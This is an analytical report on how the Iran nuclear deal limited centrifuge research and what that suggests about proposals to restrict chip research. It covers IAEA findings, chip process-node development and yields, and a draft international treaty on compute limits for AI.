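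A precise limit made disputes quicker to end, though it did not prevent them all. The deal capped Iran's stock of heavy water, which is used in certain reactors, at 130 tonnes. Iran exceeded the cap twice in 2016, by about 900 kg and then about 100 kg, and argued that it could keep the surplus until a buyer appeared. The other parties rejected this argument, and each time Iran shipped the surplus to Oman within days. The ban on keeping enriched uranium from research was just as clear, and the IAEA found no breach of it before September 2019.

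### The exit from the limits

On 8 May 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, told the country's atomic energy organisation to prepare for industrial enrichment "without any limit", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Iran only prepared for the next year, then began to withdraw from the deal in steps on 8 May 2019. It exceeded the caps on its uranium stock and enrichment level that July, and moved on to the limits on research in September.

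On 5 September Rouhani announced that Iran would drop all its research commitments by the next day. According to the IAEA's account in *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), inspectors at the pilot plant found on 7 September that Iran had installed, or was installing, 22 IR-4 centrifuges, one IR-5, 30 IR-6 centrifuges and three of the IR-6s model, a short version of the IR-6 without bellows. None was running with uranium yet. Most of the IR-6 centrifuges had probably been in place since the spring, when inspectors had counted up to 33.

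On 8 September Iran told the IAEA that it would change the pipes on four test lines so that enriched and depleted gas no longer mixed at the end. Inspectors found that day that it had already changed two of the lines. The rule against keeping the enriched gas had relied on welded pipework, and Iran undid this on the first two lines within three days of Rouhani's announcement.

The rest soon followed, according to a second report with the same title as the May one, dated 26 September. The IAEA found that a cascade of 20 IR-4s and two cascades of IR-6s, one of 10 and one of 20, were collecting enriched uranium or ready to do so. Iran was also putting full-size IR-2m and IR-4 cascades back into the pilot plant, and had started making rotor tubes from carbon fibre that inspectors had not kept under surveillance.

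By November 2020, the two lines of small test cascades had produced about 693 kg of uranium enriched to 2 percent or less, according to the IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020). That was more than a quarter of Iran's enriched uranium by weight, but a much smaller share of the enrichment work. The same report describes mechanical tests in Tehran in which three IR-4s spun together for 42 days, although the deal allowed only two.

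The table shows how Iran's advanced centrifuges moved from research into production. Its sources are the IAEA's reports, Voûte and Lincy's history of the programme, the Iran Times (2020) and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021).

| Step | Date | Months after Rouhani's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate collection of enriched gas on two test lines | 8 September 2019 | 0 |
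| A cascade of 72 IR-6s at the pilot plant | early 2020 | about 5 |
| The same cascade at 135 machines | by June 2020 | 9 |
| An IR-2m cascade in place at the main plant | by 11 October 2020 | 13 |
| Uranium gas flowing into that cascade | by 14 November 2020 | 14 |
| IR-4 and IR-6 cascades making 60 percent uranium | April 2021 | 19 |
| Six IR-2m and two IR-4 cascades enriching at the main plant | November 2021 | 26 |

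The Institute estimated that by the last of these dates, Iran's operating enrichment capacity was about 12,400 SWU a year, roughly three times that of the 5,060 IR-1s.

### How much delay the limits had bought

Iran therefore took fourteen months to go from abandoning the research limits to running its first cascade of advanced centrifuges in the main plant. This delay is the simplest measure of how far the limits had kept Iran from production, but it had several causes.

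A government in a hurry might have needed much less than fourteen months. Iran had already run full-size cascades at the pilot plant, and its operator called them "production cascades" before moving them. The building where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges burned down in an apparent act of sabotage, according to the Iran Times. Iran was also raising the pressure on other governments in stages, and Voûte and Lincy suggest that it deployed some machines partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

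The IR-2m is also a poor test of limits on research, because Iran had finished most of its research on the machine before the deal. It had installed six large IR-2m cascades at the main plant by August 2013, though it never enriched uranium with them. From then until 2020, its main task with the IR-2m was to take the machines out of storage and connect them.

The IR-6 gives better evidence. Iran was testing it in small cascades by August 2013 and was still testing about ten at a time when it stopped observing the limits six years later. Nine months later, it had 135 in one cascade, though that number had fallen to 110 by November 2020. Iran's own plan would not have allowed a full IR-6 cascade until mid-2027. The limits seem to have delayed the IR-6 for about as long as they lasted, and to have left Iran roughly a year's work short of a full cascade. But the bellows were failing in 2017,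 so nobody can be sure how much of those six years Iran would have lost anyway.

The deal did little to hold back the IR-8. Fourteen months after the limits ended, Iran was still testing only one IR-8 and one machine of a variant called the IR-8B. In Washington Institute research from September 2019, DeLozier had doubted that Iran had mastered rotors with several bellows, and thought that longer and wider machines might take it years. A limit on something a country cannot yet do appears to succeed without causing any delay.

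Manufacturing also held Iran back after the test limits ended. A December 2020 law required it to install 1,000 IR-2ms within about three months and 1,000 IR-6s by the end of 2021. Iran had installed 1,044 IR-2ms by August 2021, somewhat late, and all of them could have come from the roughly 1,170 it owned before the deal. It had to make most of the IR-6s, and that autumn it had installed about 350 of the 1,000, with 189 at its underground plant at Fordow and 164 at the pilot plant.

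### What Iran's engineers kept

The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* (2022) estimated that Iran could reverse most of its breaches within three months by shipping out or diluting uranium and storing centrifuges under seal. It treated Iran's new knowledge of the centrifuges' performance as irreversible.

How much that knowledge matters is disputed. The Arms Control Association expected only a "slight impact" on the twelve-month breakout time, because inspectors would immediately detect any attempt to reinstall stored machines. US officials, however, had concluded that breakout time would stay below a year. Early detection doesn't fully answer the objection, because estimates of breakout time already assume it, and inspectors cannot slow engineers who have learned to install better machines quickly.

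*Coming Up Short*, a 2026 post by Nate Swanson's co-author on a *Foreign Affairs* article, uses a simple model to estimate how much breakout time was lost. For the 2015 deal, the model assumes that Iran starts a breakout with 5,000 SWU a year of capacity and adds two cascades of 170 older machines each month. Iran then needs about nine months of enrichment, or closer to a year including the time to reconfigure the cascades. In 2025 Iran was installing about six cascades a month, and the model assumes that each machine does about 6 SWU a year. Under those conditions, with the same starting stock and IR-1s, breakout takes four or five months. Even if Iran began with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium, it would need only six or seven months.

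Installing two cascades a month at 0.8 SWU per machine adds about 270 SWU of annual capacity each month. Installing six a month at 6 SWU per machine adds about 6,100, over twenty times as much. The better centrifuge accounts for a factor of 7.5 and the faster installation for a factor of three, so most of the lost time comes from the centrifuge improvements that the research limits were meant to slow.

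The model has a large weakness, which its author acknowledges. It assumes that Iran has centrifuges ready to install or can make them at the 2025 rate, but wars and sabotage have damaged Iran's factories. Knowledge shortens a breakout only if a country still has materials, machine tools and workshops. If Iran had to replace those first, a breakout would take longer than six or seven months, perhaps much longer.

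### Judging the limits

Supporters of the deal point to Iran's conduct while it was in force. The Carnegie Endowment argued in October 2017 that the Trump administration had made no persuasive case that Iran was breaking the deal, and that ambiguities were inevitable in such a complicated agreement. It said the deal should be judged by whether the parties could resolve them, as they had with the IR-6. DeLozier, who also supported pressure on Iran, observed that the country had made its biggest nuclear advances when no negotiated framework restricted it.

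Critics focused on what Iran was free to learn in the meantime. In *House Subcommittee Testimony of David Albright on Assessing Iran Nuclear Deal* (April 2017), Albright called the Obama administration's enforcement "too permissive" and accused it of tolerating Iran's use of loopholes. That September he argued that the failing bellows showed Iran would never run an economic enrichment plant, and that its centrifuge work therefore made long-term sense only for weapons. He wanted permanent and much tighter limits. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy institute, objected more broadly. Its *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2017) described the constraints as "limited, temporary, and reversible" and predicted that Iran would become a threshold nuclear state even if Washington strictly enforced them.

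The broken bellows support the critics' case for a reason Albright did not stress. Iran found a serious weakness in its two best designs by testing about a dozen IR-6s and a handful of IR-8s, far below production scale. The permitted tests showed Iran's engineers which part to work on, which was some of the most useful information they could have had. But three years of such tests had not produced a reliable IR-8, and the supporters were right that the small excesses of 2017 made no visible difference.

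The limits ended mainly because the bargain behind them failed, rather than because of how negotiators designed the testing rules. Iran had accepted the limits in return for sanctions relief. After the United States withdrew that relief, Iran kept to the research rules for more than a year before breaking them in stages to exert pressure. It announced each step, and inspectors confirmed the changes within days. No hidden test programme ended the limits, and better wording would not have saved them once Iran stopped gaining from them.

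The deal's design did affect how quickly Iran could advance after the deal collapsed. Iran still had its stored IR-2ms, its pilot plant and its trained staff, so it could resume close to where it had stopped. If the deal had required Iran to destroy the IR-2ms, Iran would probably have taken longer to install the first advanced cascade at its main plant. But no clause could have erased the experience with the IR-6 that its engineers had gained legally by working with ten machines at a time.

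### The strikes and the loss of inspection

Iran restricted inspectors' access in February 2021, and the IAEA's monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing largely ended that year. Four years later, in June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day campaign that destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law the following month.

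The deal ended legally soon afterwards. It had allowed a single party to restore the pre-2015 UN sanctions, and France, Germany and the United Kingdom did so in September 2025. The European Union restored its own sanctions through measures that include the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (CFSP) 2025/1971* (2025). Iran, Russia and China rejected the move and treated the UN resolution behind the deal as having expired on 18 October 2025, the date set ten years earlier. The Western governments now hold Iran to the older UN resolutions, which require it to suspend all enrichment work, including research. Iran recognises no limit on its centrifuge research, and inspectors cannot check what research, if any, is taking place at the bombed sites.

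The IAEA is most worried about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, seen by Reuters, the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. The agency also lacks information on Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Two days after the agency's report, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry ruled out better cooperation while the present situation lasts, but said Iran would honour the Non-Proliferation Treaty while it remained a member.

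Iran's progress on centrifuges makes such a plant more dangerous. Turning about 49 kg of 60 percent uranium into one bomb's worth of weapon-grade material takes roughly 62 SWU, if the operators leave the waste at 20 percent. A cascade of 175 IR-6s, which Goldston calculated would provide 912 SWU a year, could do that in about 25 days once running. The same number of IR-1s would need more than five months.

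## How a new chip process gets from research to volume production

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process node, build the factories and reach high-volume production (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

A centrifuge developer starts with one machine and adds more of the same, but a chipmaker has to develop many hundreds of manufacturing steps and make them all work on one wafer. Early tests therefore cover parts of the process rather than small numbers of finished chips. The stages overlap, and the times given for the early ones are rough estimates.

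| Stage | What goes in | Usual length | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and device research | Single transistors and thin films, sometimes on pieces of a wafer | Often ten years | Universities, shared research centres, company laboratories |
| Experiments on a few steps | Wafers that go through one part of the process | Days to weeks each | Shared pilot lines, company development fabs |
| Full-flow test wafers | Memory arrays and test structures | Months per wafer, years in all | Company development fabs, pilot lines |
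| Process design kits | Measurements from the test wafers | Several versions over two years or so | Modelling teams at the chipmaker |
| Shared trial runs | Several customers' designs on one mask set | Months per run | Development fab or first production fab |
| Risk production | Customers' real products | About a year | First production fab |
| Volume production | The same products in large numbers | Five years or more | Production fabs |

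Companies publish almost no wafer counts for the stages before volume production. The usual unit of an experiment is the lot, a group of up to 25 wafers that moves through the fab in a sealed carrier.

### From single transistors to complete wafers

Materials and device researchers look for a transistor shape, an insulator or a wiring metal that could outperform the present one. A university laboratory can do much of this with older equipment, because one working transistor is enough to show that an idea is sound. Ideas that need the industry's own machines usually move to a shared centre, such as imec in Belgium or the Albany complex in New York State, where IBM does its chip research. Current subjects include transistors stacked on top of each other, gallium nitride combined with silicon, and ruthenium wiring, according to Intel's announcement for the VLSI Symposium, a chip research conference.

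This research comes years before production. In 2017, IBM and its partners showed a test chip with nanosheet transistors, which are now the basis of the 2 nm generation. TSMC began selling chips that use them about eight years later.

Process engineers next work on a few steps at a time, using "short loops" in which a wafer goes through only the steps under study. To develop one layer of wiring, for example, they might deposit an insulator, print and etch the trenches, and fill them with metal. They then use electron microscopes and electrical probes to check whether the lines have the right width, whether the metal fills the trenches, and how much the result varies across the wafer. Because a short loop skips most of the process, engineers can try many settings in the time it would take to process one complete wafer.

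A full-flow wafer goes through every step. At this point it carries test structures and arrays of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, instead of a customer's product. Each test structure, such as a long chain of contacts or a row of single transistors, exposes one kind of fault. An SRAM array repeats the same tightly packed cell millions of times, so when a bit fails the electrical test, engineers know exactly where to look under the microscope.

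Waiting for wafers is the slow part of developing a new process. If a wafer takes three months in the fab and a few more weeks to measure, engineers get about three chances a year to correct a fault that shows up only at the end. Running more lots in parallel lets them test more ideas at once, but each result still takes just as long.

These stages are unusually public at the Japanese company Rapidus, because the government pays for most of the work. Its engineers first developed a 2 nm process at IBM's laboratory in Albany. DQIndia's *Rapidus achieves significant milestone with prototyping of 2nm GAA transistors* gives the dates for its pilot line at Chitose, in northern Japan. Rapidus broke ground in September 2023, received its EUV machine in December 2024 and printed a first pattern with it on 1 April 2025. By June it had connected more than 200 machines, and in July it had working transistors.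 It plans volume production in fiscal 2027, so going from a working transistor to a saleable product should take about two years or more.

Japan's economy ministry (METI) sets annual tasks for the chipmaker Rapidus. For fiscal 2026, METI (2026) capped support at 631.5 billion yen and required the company to release a design kit, test its fast-turnaround production system and reach the year's target for defect density. Another METI document puts research and development at about 2.6 trillion yen and investment in volume production at 1.6 trillion, and makes later support depend on strict monitoring of progress. So at least one government already monitors a leading process stage by stage, though Rapidus has a financial incentive to cooperate because the ministry funds it.

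### Bringing in customers' designs

A foundry, meaning a company that makes chips for others, has to tell chip designers what its process can do long before the process is ready. It does this with a process design kit, which contains rules for how close together shapes on the chip may be, mathematical models of the transistors, and files for the designers' software. Early versions are based largely on simulation and a few test wafers, and let customers estimate a chip's speed and size. Later versions contain measured values, and a version near 1.0 is stable enough to use for designing a real product.

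Intel's next node, 14A, is at this stage. In July, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan reported that version 0.5 of the kit was complete (Intel, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, 2026). The company released version 0.9 in October, according to *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026). Volume production is due in 2028, so customers get a nearly final kit roughly one to two years ahead.

Customers then send in trial designs. A mask set for a leading node costs tens of millions of dollars, so a foundry often puts several customers' designs on one set and divides the cost. These shared runs show whether customers' circuits behave as the kit predicts, and how well the process works on shapes the foundry's own engineers didn't draw. In July 2026, TSMC's customers were already handing over finished designs ("taping out") for its A14 node, two years before its planned volume production.

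In risk production, the fab makes customers' actual products before it has fully qualified the process. Customers accept the risk of poor yield or a late process change in exchange for getting chips early. Meanwhile, the fab runs chips at high temperature and voltage to find out how they age. Risk production for both A14 and 14A is due to start in 2027, and volume production in 2028.

A variant of an existing process takes less time to reach volume production than a new node does. TSMC introduced N3X, a version of its 3 nm process for fast processors, in 2023, qualified it in 2024 and began volume production in 2025, according to its annual report. The factory was already running most of the steps in N3X.

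### Yield and the size of the die

A process can make excellent transistors and still be useless for large chips. Suppose that fatal defects, such as a stray particle or a broken wire, fall at random on the wafer with an average density D per square centimetre. A die of area A then has A × D fatal defects on average, and the chance that it has none is approximately

Y = e^(−A × D).

Because yield falls exponentially with die area, the same defect density can be acceptable for phone chips but too high for AI accelerators. The table compares a 100-square-millimetre phone processor with an 814-square-millimetre die, the size of the H100's, and assumes that 60 of the larger dies fit on a wafer.

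| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of the phone chip | Yield of the AI die | Working AI dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | less than one in ten million | none |
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% | one in every 57 wafers |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.7% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% | 27 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% | 40 |

Reducing the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the phone chip's yield by half and the AI die's yield about 26-fold. This is one reason phone chips usually come first on a new node. Apple was selling phones with 5 nm chips in 2020, two years before Nvidia's H100 went on sale.

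The formula also helps in reading companies' progress reports. Wei said in July 2026 that A14 had reached close to 90 percent yield on 256-megabit SRAM arrays, which sounds nearly finished. But A14 will fit 48 megabits of SRAM into a square millimetre, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a report on TSMC's November roadmap. An array of 256 megabits would therefore cover only about 5.3 square millimetres, and a 90 percent yield on that area means

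D = −ln(0.9) / 0.053 ≈ 2 fatal defects per cm².

At that density, about one in seven phone chips would work, and almost no H100-sized dies would. This estimate is crude because memory cells are packed more tightly than ordinary logic, which makes them easier to ruin, and because Wei did not say whether the figure included arrays repaired with spare rows of cells. Even so, a process that makes good small memories two years before production may have most of its yield improvement ahead of it.

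Chip designers can also work around defects. The H100's die has 144 identical processor blocks, and Nvidia sells it with no more than 132 of them switched on, so a die with a defect in one block can still be usable. If a die could work despite any single defect, its yield would be e^(−AD) × (1 + AD). At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield would be 80 percent instead of 44 percent. Real yields fall between the two figures because some parts of the die have no spares.

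A low yield mainly raises the cost of each working die. By most estimates, a leading AI accelerator sells for about as much as a whole wafer, so a government or company that wanted the computing power badly enough could accept two or three working dies per wafer. Iran made a similar choice when it enriched most of its uranium with the unreliable IR-1 centrifuge.

### Why volume itself teaches

Yield keeps improving long after production starts, because some faults are too rare to study in a development fab. Suppose a fault ruins one AI die in 2,000, and engineers need to see 30 examples to find the cause. At 60 dies per wafer, that takes 1,000 wafers. A development line that ran one 25-wafer lot of the design each week would need 40 weeks, while a fab making 10,000 wafers a month would need three days. Rare faults in centrifuges are similarly hard to study in small cascades.

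Much of the improvement in a chip process can come during production, as it did with Intel's 18A node, the one before 14A. When production began in October 2025, yields were high enough to ship laptop processors but too low for normal profit margins, chief financial officer David Zinsner told analysts in remarks quoted by SemiWiki. Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress* reports that yield had been rising by about 7 percent a month. If that is a relative increase, yield doubles in about ten months. Between January and July 2026, Intel cut the cost of its main 18A laptop chip by roughly half, and it expected a further 20 percent reduction by the end of the year.

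More data, as well as more wafers, helped improve yields. According to TrendForce, Zinsner said that Intel had begun sharing more of its manufacturing data with its vendors, and that this closer collaboration made a dramatic difference to yields. Intel had first worked on stabilising the transistors' performance, then turned to yield.

TSMC pays for the same kind of learning. It warned in July that steeply increasing 2 nm production would lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. The margin fell in the third quarter, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments of 2 nm chips.

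The improvements come from experiments on the production line. Engineers give half the wafers in a batch a slightly different etching time or film thickness, then compare the yields of the two halves. If the change helps, it becomes part of the standard process. A production fab that stopped experimenting could not raise its yield or develop process variants such as N3X.

TSMC therefore keeps the early production of a new node close to its researchers. According to TrendForce, it is expanding its first 2 nm production in Taiwan because the work needs close integration with research and development. However, industry sources told SemiWiki that 2 nm volume production began near Kaohsiung, in the south of the island, rather than at the Hsinchu fab beside the research centre where TSMC developed the process. TSMC can evidently move a new process to another site while still improving it.

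Research and production also cannot be distinguished by the machines they use. Much of the equipment can serve several nodes, which differ in their masks, the order of the steps and the settings for each machine. TSMC, for example, is converting equipment from its 5 nm lines to make 3 nm wafers.

### Where the leading companies stood in late 2026

Three companies were making chips in volume on processes with names below 3 nm. TSMC's N2 entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. Intel was using 18A for laptop and server processors. According to TrendForce, Samsung had begun mass production on its first 2 nm process, SF2, by the third quarter of 2025. SamMobile (2026) reported that Samsung planned to start producing a second version, SF2P, during 2026.

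| Company | In volume production below 3 nm | Next processes | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N2 | A16 | around the end of 2026 |
| | | A14 | 2028 |
| | | A13 and A12 | 2029 |
| Intel | 18A | 14A | 2028 |
| Samsung | SF2 | further 2 nm versions | from 2026 |
| Rapidus | none | 2 nm | fiscal 2027 |
| SMIC | none known | no published roadmap | no published date |

The leading edge also includes upgrades to nodes already in production. According to TrendForce (2025), TSMC planned to begin making N2P, an improved N2, in the second half of 2026. In 2028 it will follow with N2U, which should be about 4 percent faster than N2P at the same power and which customers can adopt without a major redesign. Intel began risk production of 18A-P, a similar upgrade to 18A, in the second quarter of 2026.

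A process can be technically ready and still not reach volume production if nobody orders chips on it. Customers were committing to the next full nodes at different rates. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October earnings call, that more customers were working with TSMC on A14 than on N2 at the same stage. Intel's October results did not name an outside customer for high-volume production on 14A. Rapidus had about 60 potential customers but no commitment to volume orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

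SMIC, China's largest foundry, is some years behind TSMC and Samsung. Export controls have kept it from buying EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines that use 193-nanometre light. The most advanced SMIC chip known at the end of 2025, a Huawei phone processor, was less dense than the 5 nm chips that TSMC and Samsung had introduced five years earlier.

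A rule of "no research below 3 nm" would therefore apply to products already on sale. It would stop the yield experiments on N2, 18A and SF2 as well as the work on A14 and 14A. The 2 nm share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 3 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 8 percent in the third (黃, 2026, *台積電財報*), and most of that production probably went into phones and ordinary processors. A rule that left current products alone would have to start at the next node, which in late 2026 means A14 at TSMC and 14A at Intel.

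A16 is harder to classify. It was ready for production in 2026, with volume production expected around the end of the year, but the first chips made on it will appear about a year later. Nvidia is reportedly its first customer, for AI accelerators. A rule based on the start of volume production could include or exempt A16 depending on whether the rule took effect in November or February.

### What identifies a node

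Node names are only labels, so they would make a poor legal boundary even with the right date. If they were actual lengths, a circuit's area would shrink with the square of the number in the name. The table compares that prediction with the area saving each company reports. TSMC's A14 and A13 stand for 14 and 13 ångströms, or 1.4 and 1.3 nm.

| Step | Area saving if the names were lengths | Area saving reported |
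|---|---|---|
| Samsung 3 nm to 2 nm | 56% | 5% |
| TSMC N2 to A14 | 51% | about 17% |
| TSMC A14 to A13 | 14% | just over 6% |

The Samsung figure comes from Fudzilla's *Samsung shows off its 2nm GAA performance* (2025). The A14 figure is TSMC's claimed density gain of close to 20 percent, converted to area. Korean news outlets reported in 2024 that Samsung had renamed its second-generation 3 nm process as 2 nm, which would explain the small reduction in area. If a law banned work below "3 nm", a company could do the reverse and sell a better process under an older name.

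Physical features are a sounder basis for defining a process than a name such as "3 nm", because no important features on a 3 nm-class chip are 3 nanometres apart. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate, the part that switches it, to the next. The metal pitch is the distance between neighbouring wires in the tightest wiring layer. In the 3 nm class, the gate pitch is about 45 to 50 nanometres and the smallest metal pitch is in the twenties.

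Transistor density depends on the layout of cells as well as on the two pitches. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, small blocks that each perform one logical operation. A simple cell with four transistors might be three gate pitches wide and six metal pitches high. With a gate pitch of 48 nanometres and a metal pitch of 24 nanometres, it measures 144 by 144 nanometres, which gives about 193 million transistors per square millimetre. If engineers fit the same cell into a height of five metal pitches, the density rises by 20 percent, to about 231 million, without a change in either pitch. A limit on pitch alone would therefore allow a gain as large as the one TSMC claims for A14.

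The type of transistor is easier to recognise. In the FinFET, used in most leading chips since the early 2010s, current flows through an upright fin of silicon with the gate on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, it flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets with the gate wrapped around each one, which gives better control over the current. TSMC switched to this type with N2 and Intel with 18A, but Samsung had already switched at 3 nm, so a ban on gate-all-around transistors would have covered Samsung's "3 nm" chips but not TSMC's. A14 uses a second generation of the same type. Transistors stacked on top of one another, which are now in research, would be a clearer break from earlier types.

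Backside power delivery is another visible change. Chips normally carry both power and signals in wiring on the front of the wafer. With backside delivery, the fab thins the wafer and puts the power lines on the back, which leaves more room in front for signals and can allow shorter cells. Intel introduced this with 18A. TSMC's A16 is essentially N2P with backside power added, but TSMC gave it a new node name. Samsung calls its backside-power process SF2Z and counts it among six versions of 2 nm, according to SamMobile (2026).

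A legal definition would probably need to combine several measurements, such as both pitches, SRAM density, the transistor type and the position of the power lines. Outsiders can check most of these on a finished chip. For TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026), analysts took the processor out of a Galaxy S26+ phone and used microscopes to examine its transistors, wiring and materials. Samsung was already selling that phone, but a process still in development has no chips on the market, so an inspector would have to take the same measurements on test wafers inside the fab.

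## Why some propose restricting chip research, and how much computing it would withhold

Most government restrictions on chips limit who may buy them. A few writers have proposed limiting how good chips may become.

### The case for slower chips

*Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argued that governments could slow the growth of computing power by regulating chip factories. Moore's law is the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Gwern was concerned with whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulation would need enormous computing power, while an AI designed from scratch might depend more on clever algorithms. Slower hardware would therefore make emulation less likely to come first.

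Gwern argues that governments could end Moore's law by stopping either research or production. If research stopped, manufacturers could refine their existing processes for a while, but the savings would soon run out. Research would be useless without fabs, because engineers could make new chips only by hand in small batches. Regulators would have few places to watch, since only five manufacturers could make chips of the 22 and 20 nm generations, down from about 20 at 130 nm. The cost of a fab rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to about $5 billion in 2010. If chipmakers tried to escape regulation by building small, scattered fabs, they would lose economies of scale and chips would cost more, which would still slow computing.

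Gwern asked only whether a slowdown is feasible and did not claim that governments should impose one. Gwern also warned that a slowdown would keep processors expensive, especially for poorer countries, and that delays in economic growth cause deaths.

In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, Burns (2024) proposes capping how tightly transistors are packed, mainly to save energy. Tighter packing concentrates their heat, and the industry has responded with fans, copper pipes and liquid cooling. The cap would aim for "computational sufficiency", meaning no more computing than people need, but Burns proposes no figure for it. But smaller transistors also use less energy per operation. Burns cites an estimate that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023, and regards this as a by-product of tighter packing. A cap would give up some of that gain, so it would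 save energy only if it also discouraged a good deal of computing.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in California that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty's main controls apply to the use of chips. It would ban using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train an AI model and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

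Article VIII of the draft also limits research, including work on advances in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components" and on the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A division of the treaty's technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review, and prevent prohibited research. Under the draft, the division would decide which rule applies to a new process node.

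Article VI separately allows a cap on the number of AI chips made each year. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and expand modestly, but would prevent a country from stockpiling enough chips to build superintelligence soon after leaving the treaty. The draft therefore allows limits on both the number and the quality of chips, as the Iran deal limited both for centrifuges.

### Two reasons that call for different limits

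Scher and colleagues want to restrict chip design because a data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about 1,000. If chips did three times as much work per joule, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw as much power as about 3,300 H100s do now. Better centrifuges raised the same concern, that secret enrichment plants would be easier to hide.

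Proponents want to restrict manufacturing research because a new method could produce chips nobody was tracking. The proposed treaty's monitoring depends on only a few companies being able to make AI chips. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, ASML makes all the EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate fast memory production.

This concern about untracked chips barely applies to the next node, A14, because TSMC will make those chips in its own expensive fabs, where the treaty's inspectors would already be. A cheap way to print fine patterns without EUV machines would be a much bigger problem for the treaty, even if the resulting chips were no better than today's. The concern about hidden data centres does apply to A14, because its chips will do more work per joule. The two concerns therefore call for different rules.

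Scher and colleagues seem too optimistic about chip manufacturing when they hope that the research limits will do negligible damage outside AI. The same process can make both AI chips and phone chips, even though inspectors can tell a finished AI chip by its large, fast memory and its circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. According to TrendForce, TSMC's N2, A14 and A13 are aimed at phones and personal devices, while A16 and A12 are aimed at AI and other heavy computing. The draft leaves the definition of "AI-relevant" chips for an annex, and depending on that definition, a ban on better ways to make them could stop A14 before it was used in any phone.

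### What a new node adds

TSMC expects A14 to be up to 15 percent faster than N2 at the same power, or to use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology* (2025).

The speed and power figures are alternative uses of the same improvement, so multiplying them would count it twice. Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, but their power use rises roughly with the square of the voltage multiplied by the speed. A designer can lower the voltage to save power or keep it up to gain speed. A chip that does the same work with 70 percent of the power does 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much work per joule, while one that runs 15 percent faster at the same power does 1.15 times as much.

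Figures from TSMC (2026) for N2U show that smaller upgrades give much less. The A16 figures come from a conference abstract that a reader quoted on Tom's Hardware.

| Step | Extra speed at the same power | Or power saved at the same speed | Work per joule if all of the gain goes to saving power |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 to A14 | up to 15% | up to 30% | up to 1.43 times |
| N2P to A16 | 8–10% | 15–20% | 1.18–1.25 times |
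| N2P to N2U | 3–4% | 8–10% | 1.09–1.11 times |

If each full node brought the same gain as A14, two nodes would multiply the work per joule by 1.43² = 2.04 and three nodes by 1.43³ = 2.9. If a node also arrived every two and a half to three years, the pace from N2 to A14, work per joule would grow by 13 to 15 percent a year, and the third node after N2 would arrive in 2033 or 2034. These figures are generous because they assume TSMC's best case for every node.

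The gain is smaller for a chip whose size and power stay the same. On A14, such a chip could hold about 20 percent more transistors. At the old speed, it would use 84 percent of the old power. The designer could use the spare power to run the chip about 7 percent faster, an estimate interpolated from TSMC's two figures. The total gain is then about 1.3 times per node, or a little over 2 times for three nodes.

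Iran's research limits withheld a bigger improvement than blocking a single chip node like A14 would. An IR-6 does roughly seven or eight times as much enrichment as an IR-1, and an IR-8 does about sixteen times as much. Chipmakers would need five or six nodes like A14, or about 15 years, to increase computing per joule by the same factor as the IR-6 increased enrichment. Matching the IR-8 would take nearly eight nodes and more than 20 years.

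Export controls on finished chips have also withheld more computing performance than three nodes would add. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimated that US rules created a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips. Recently proposed changes to the rules could shrink that gap to 3.54-fold, which is still more than the gain from three nodes.

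### Where progress in AI chips comes from

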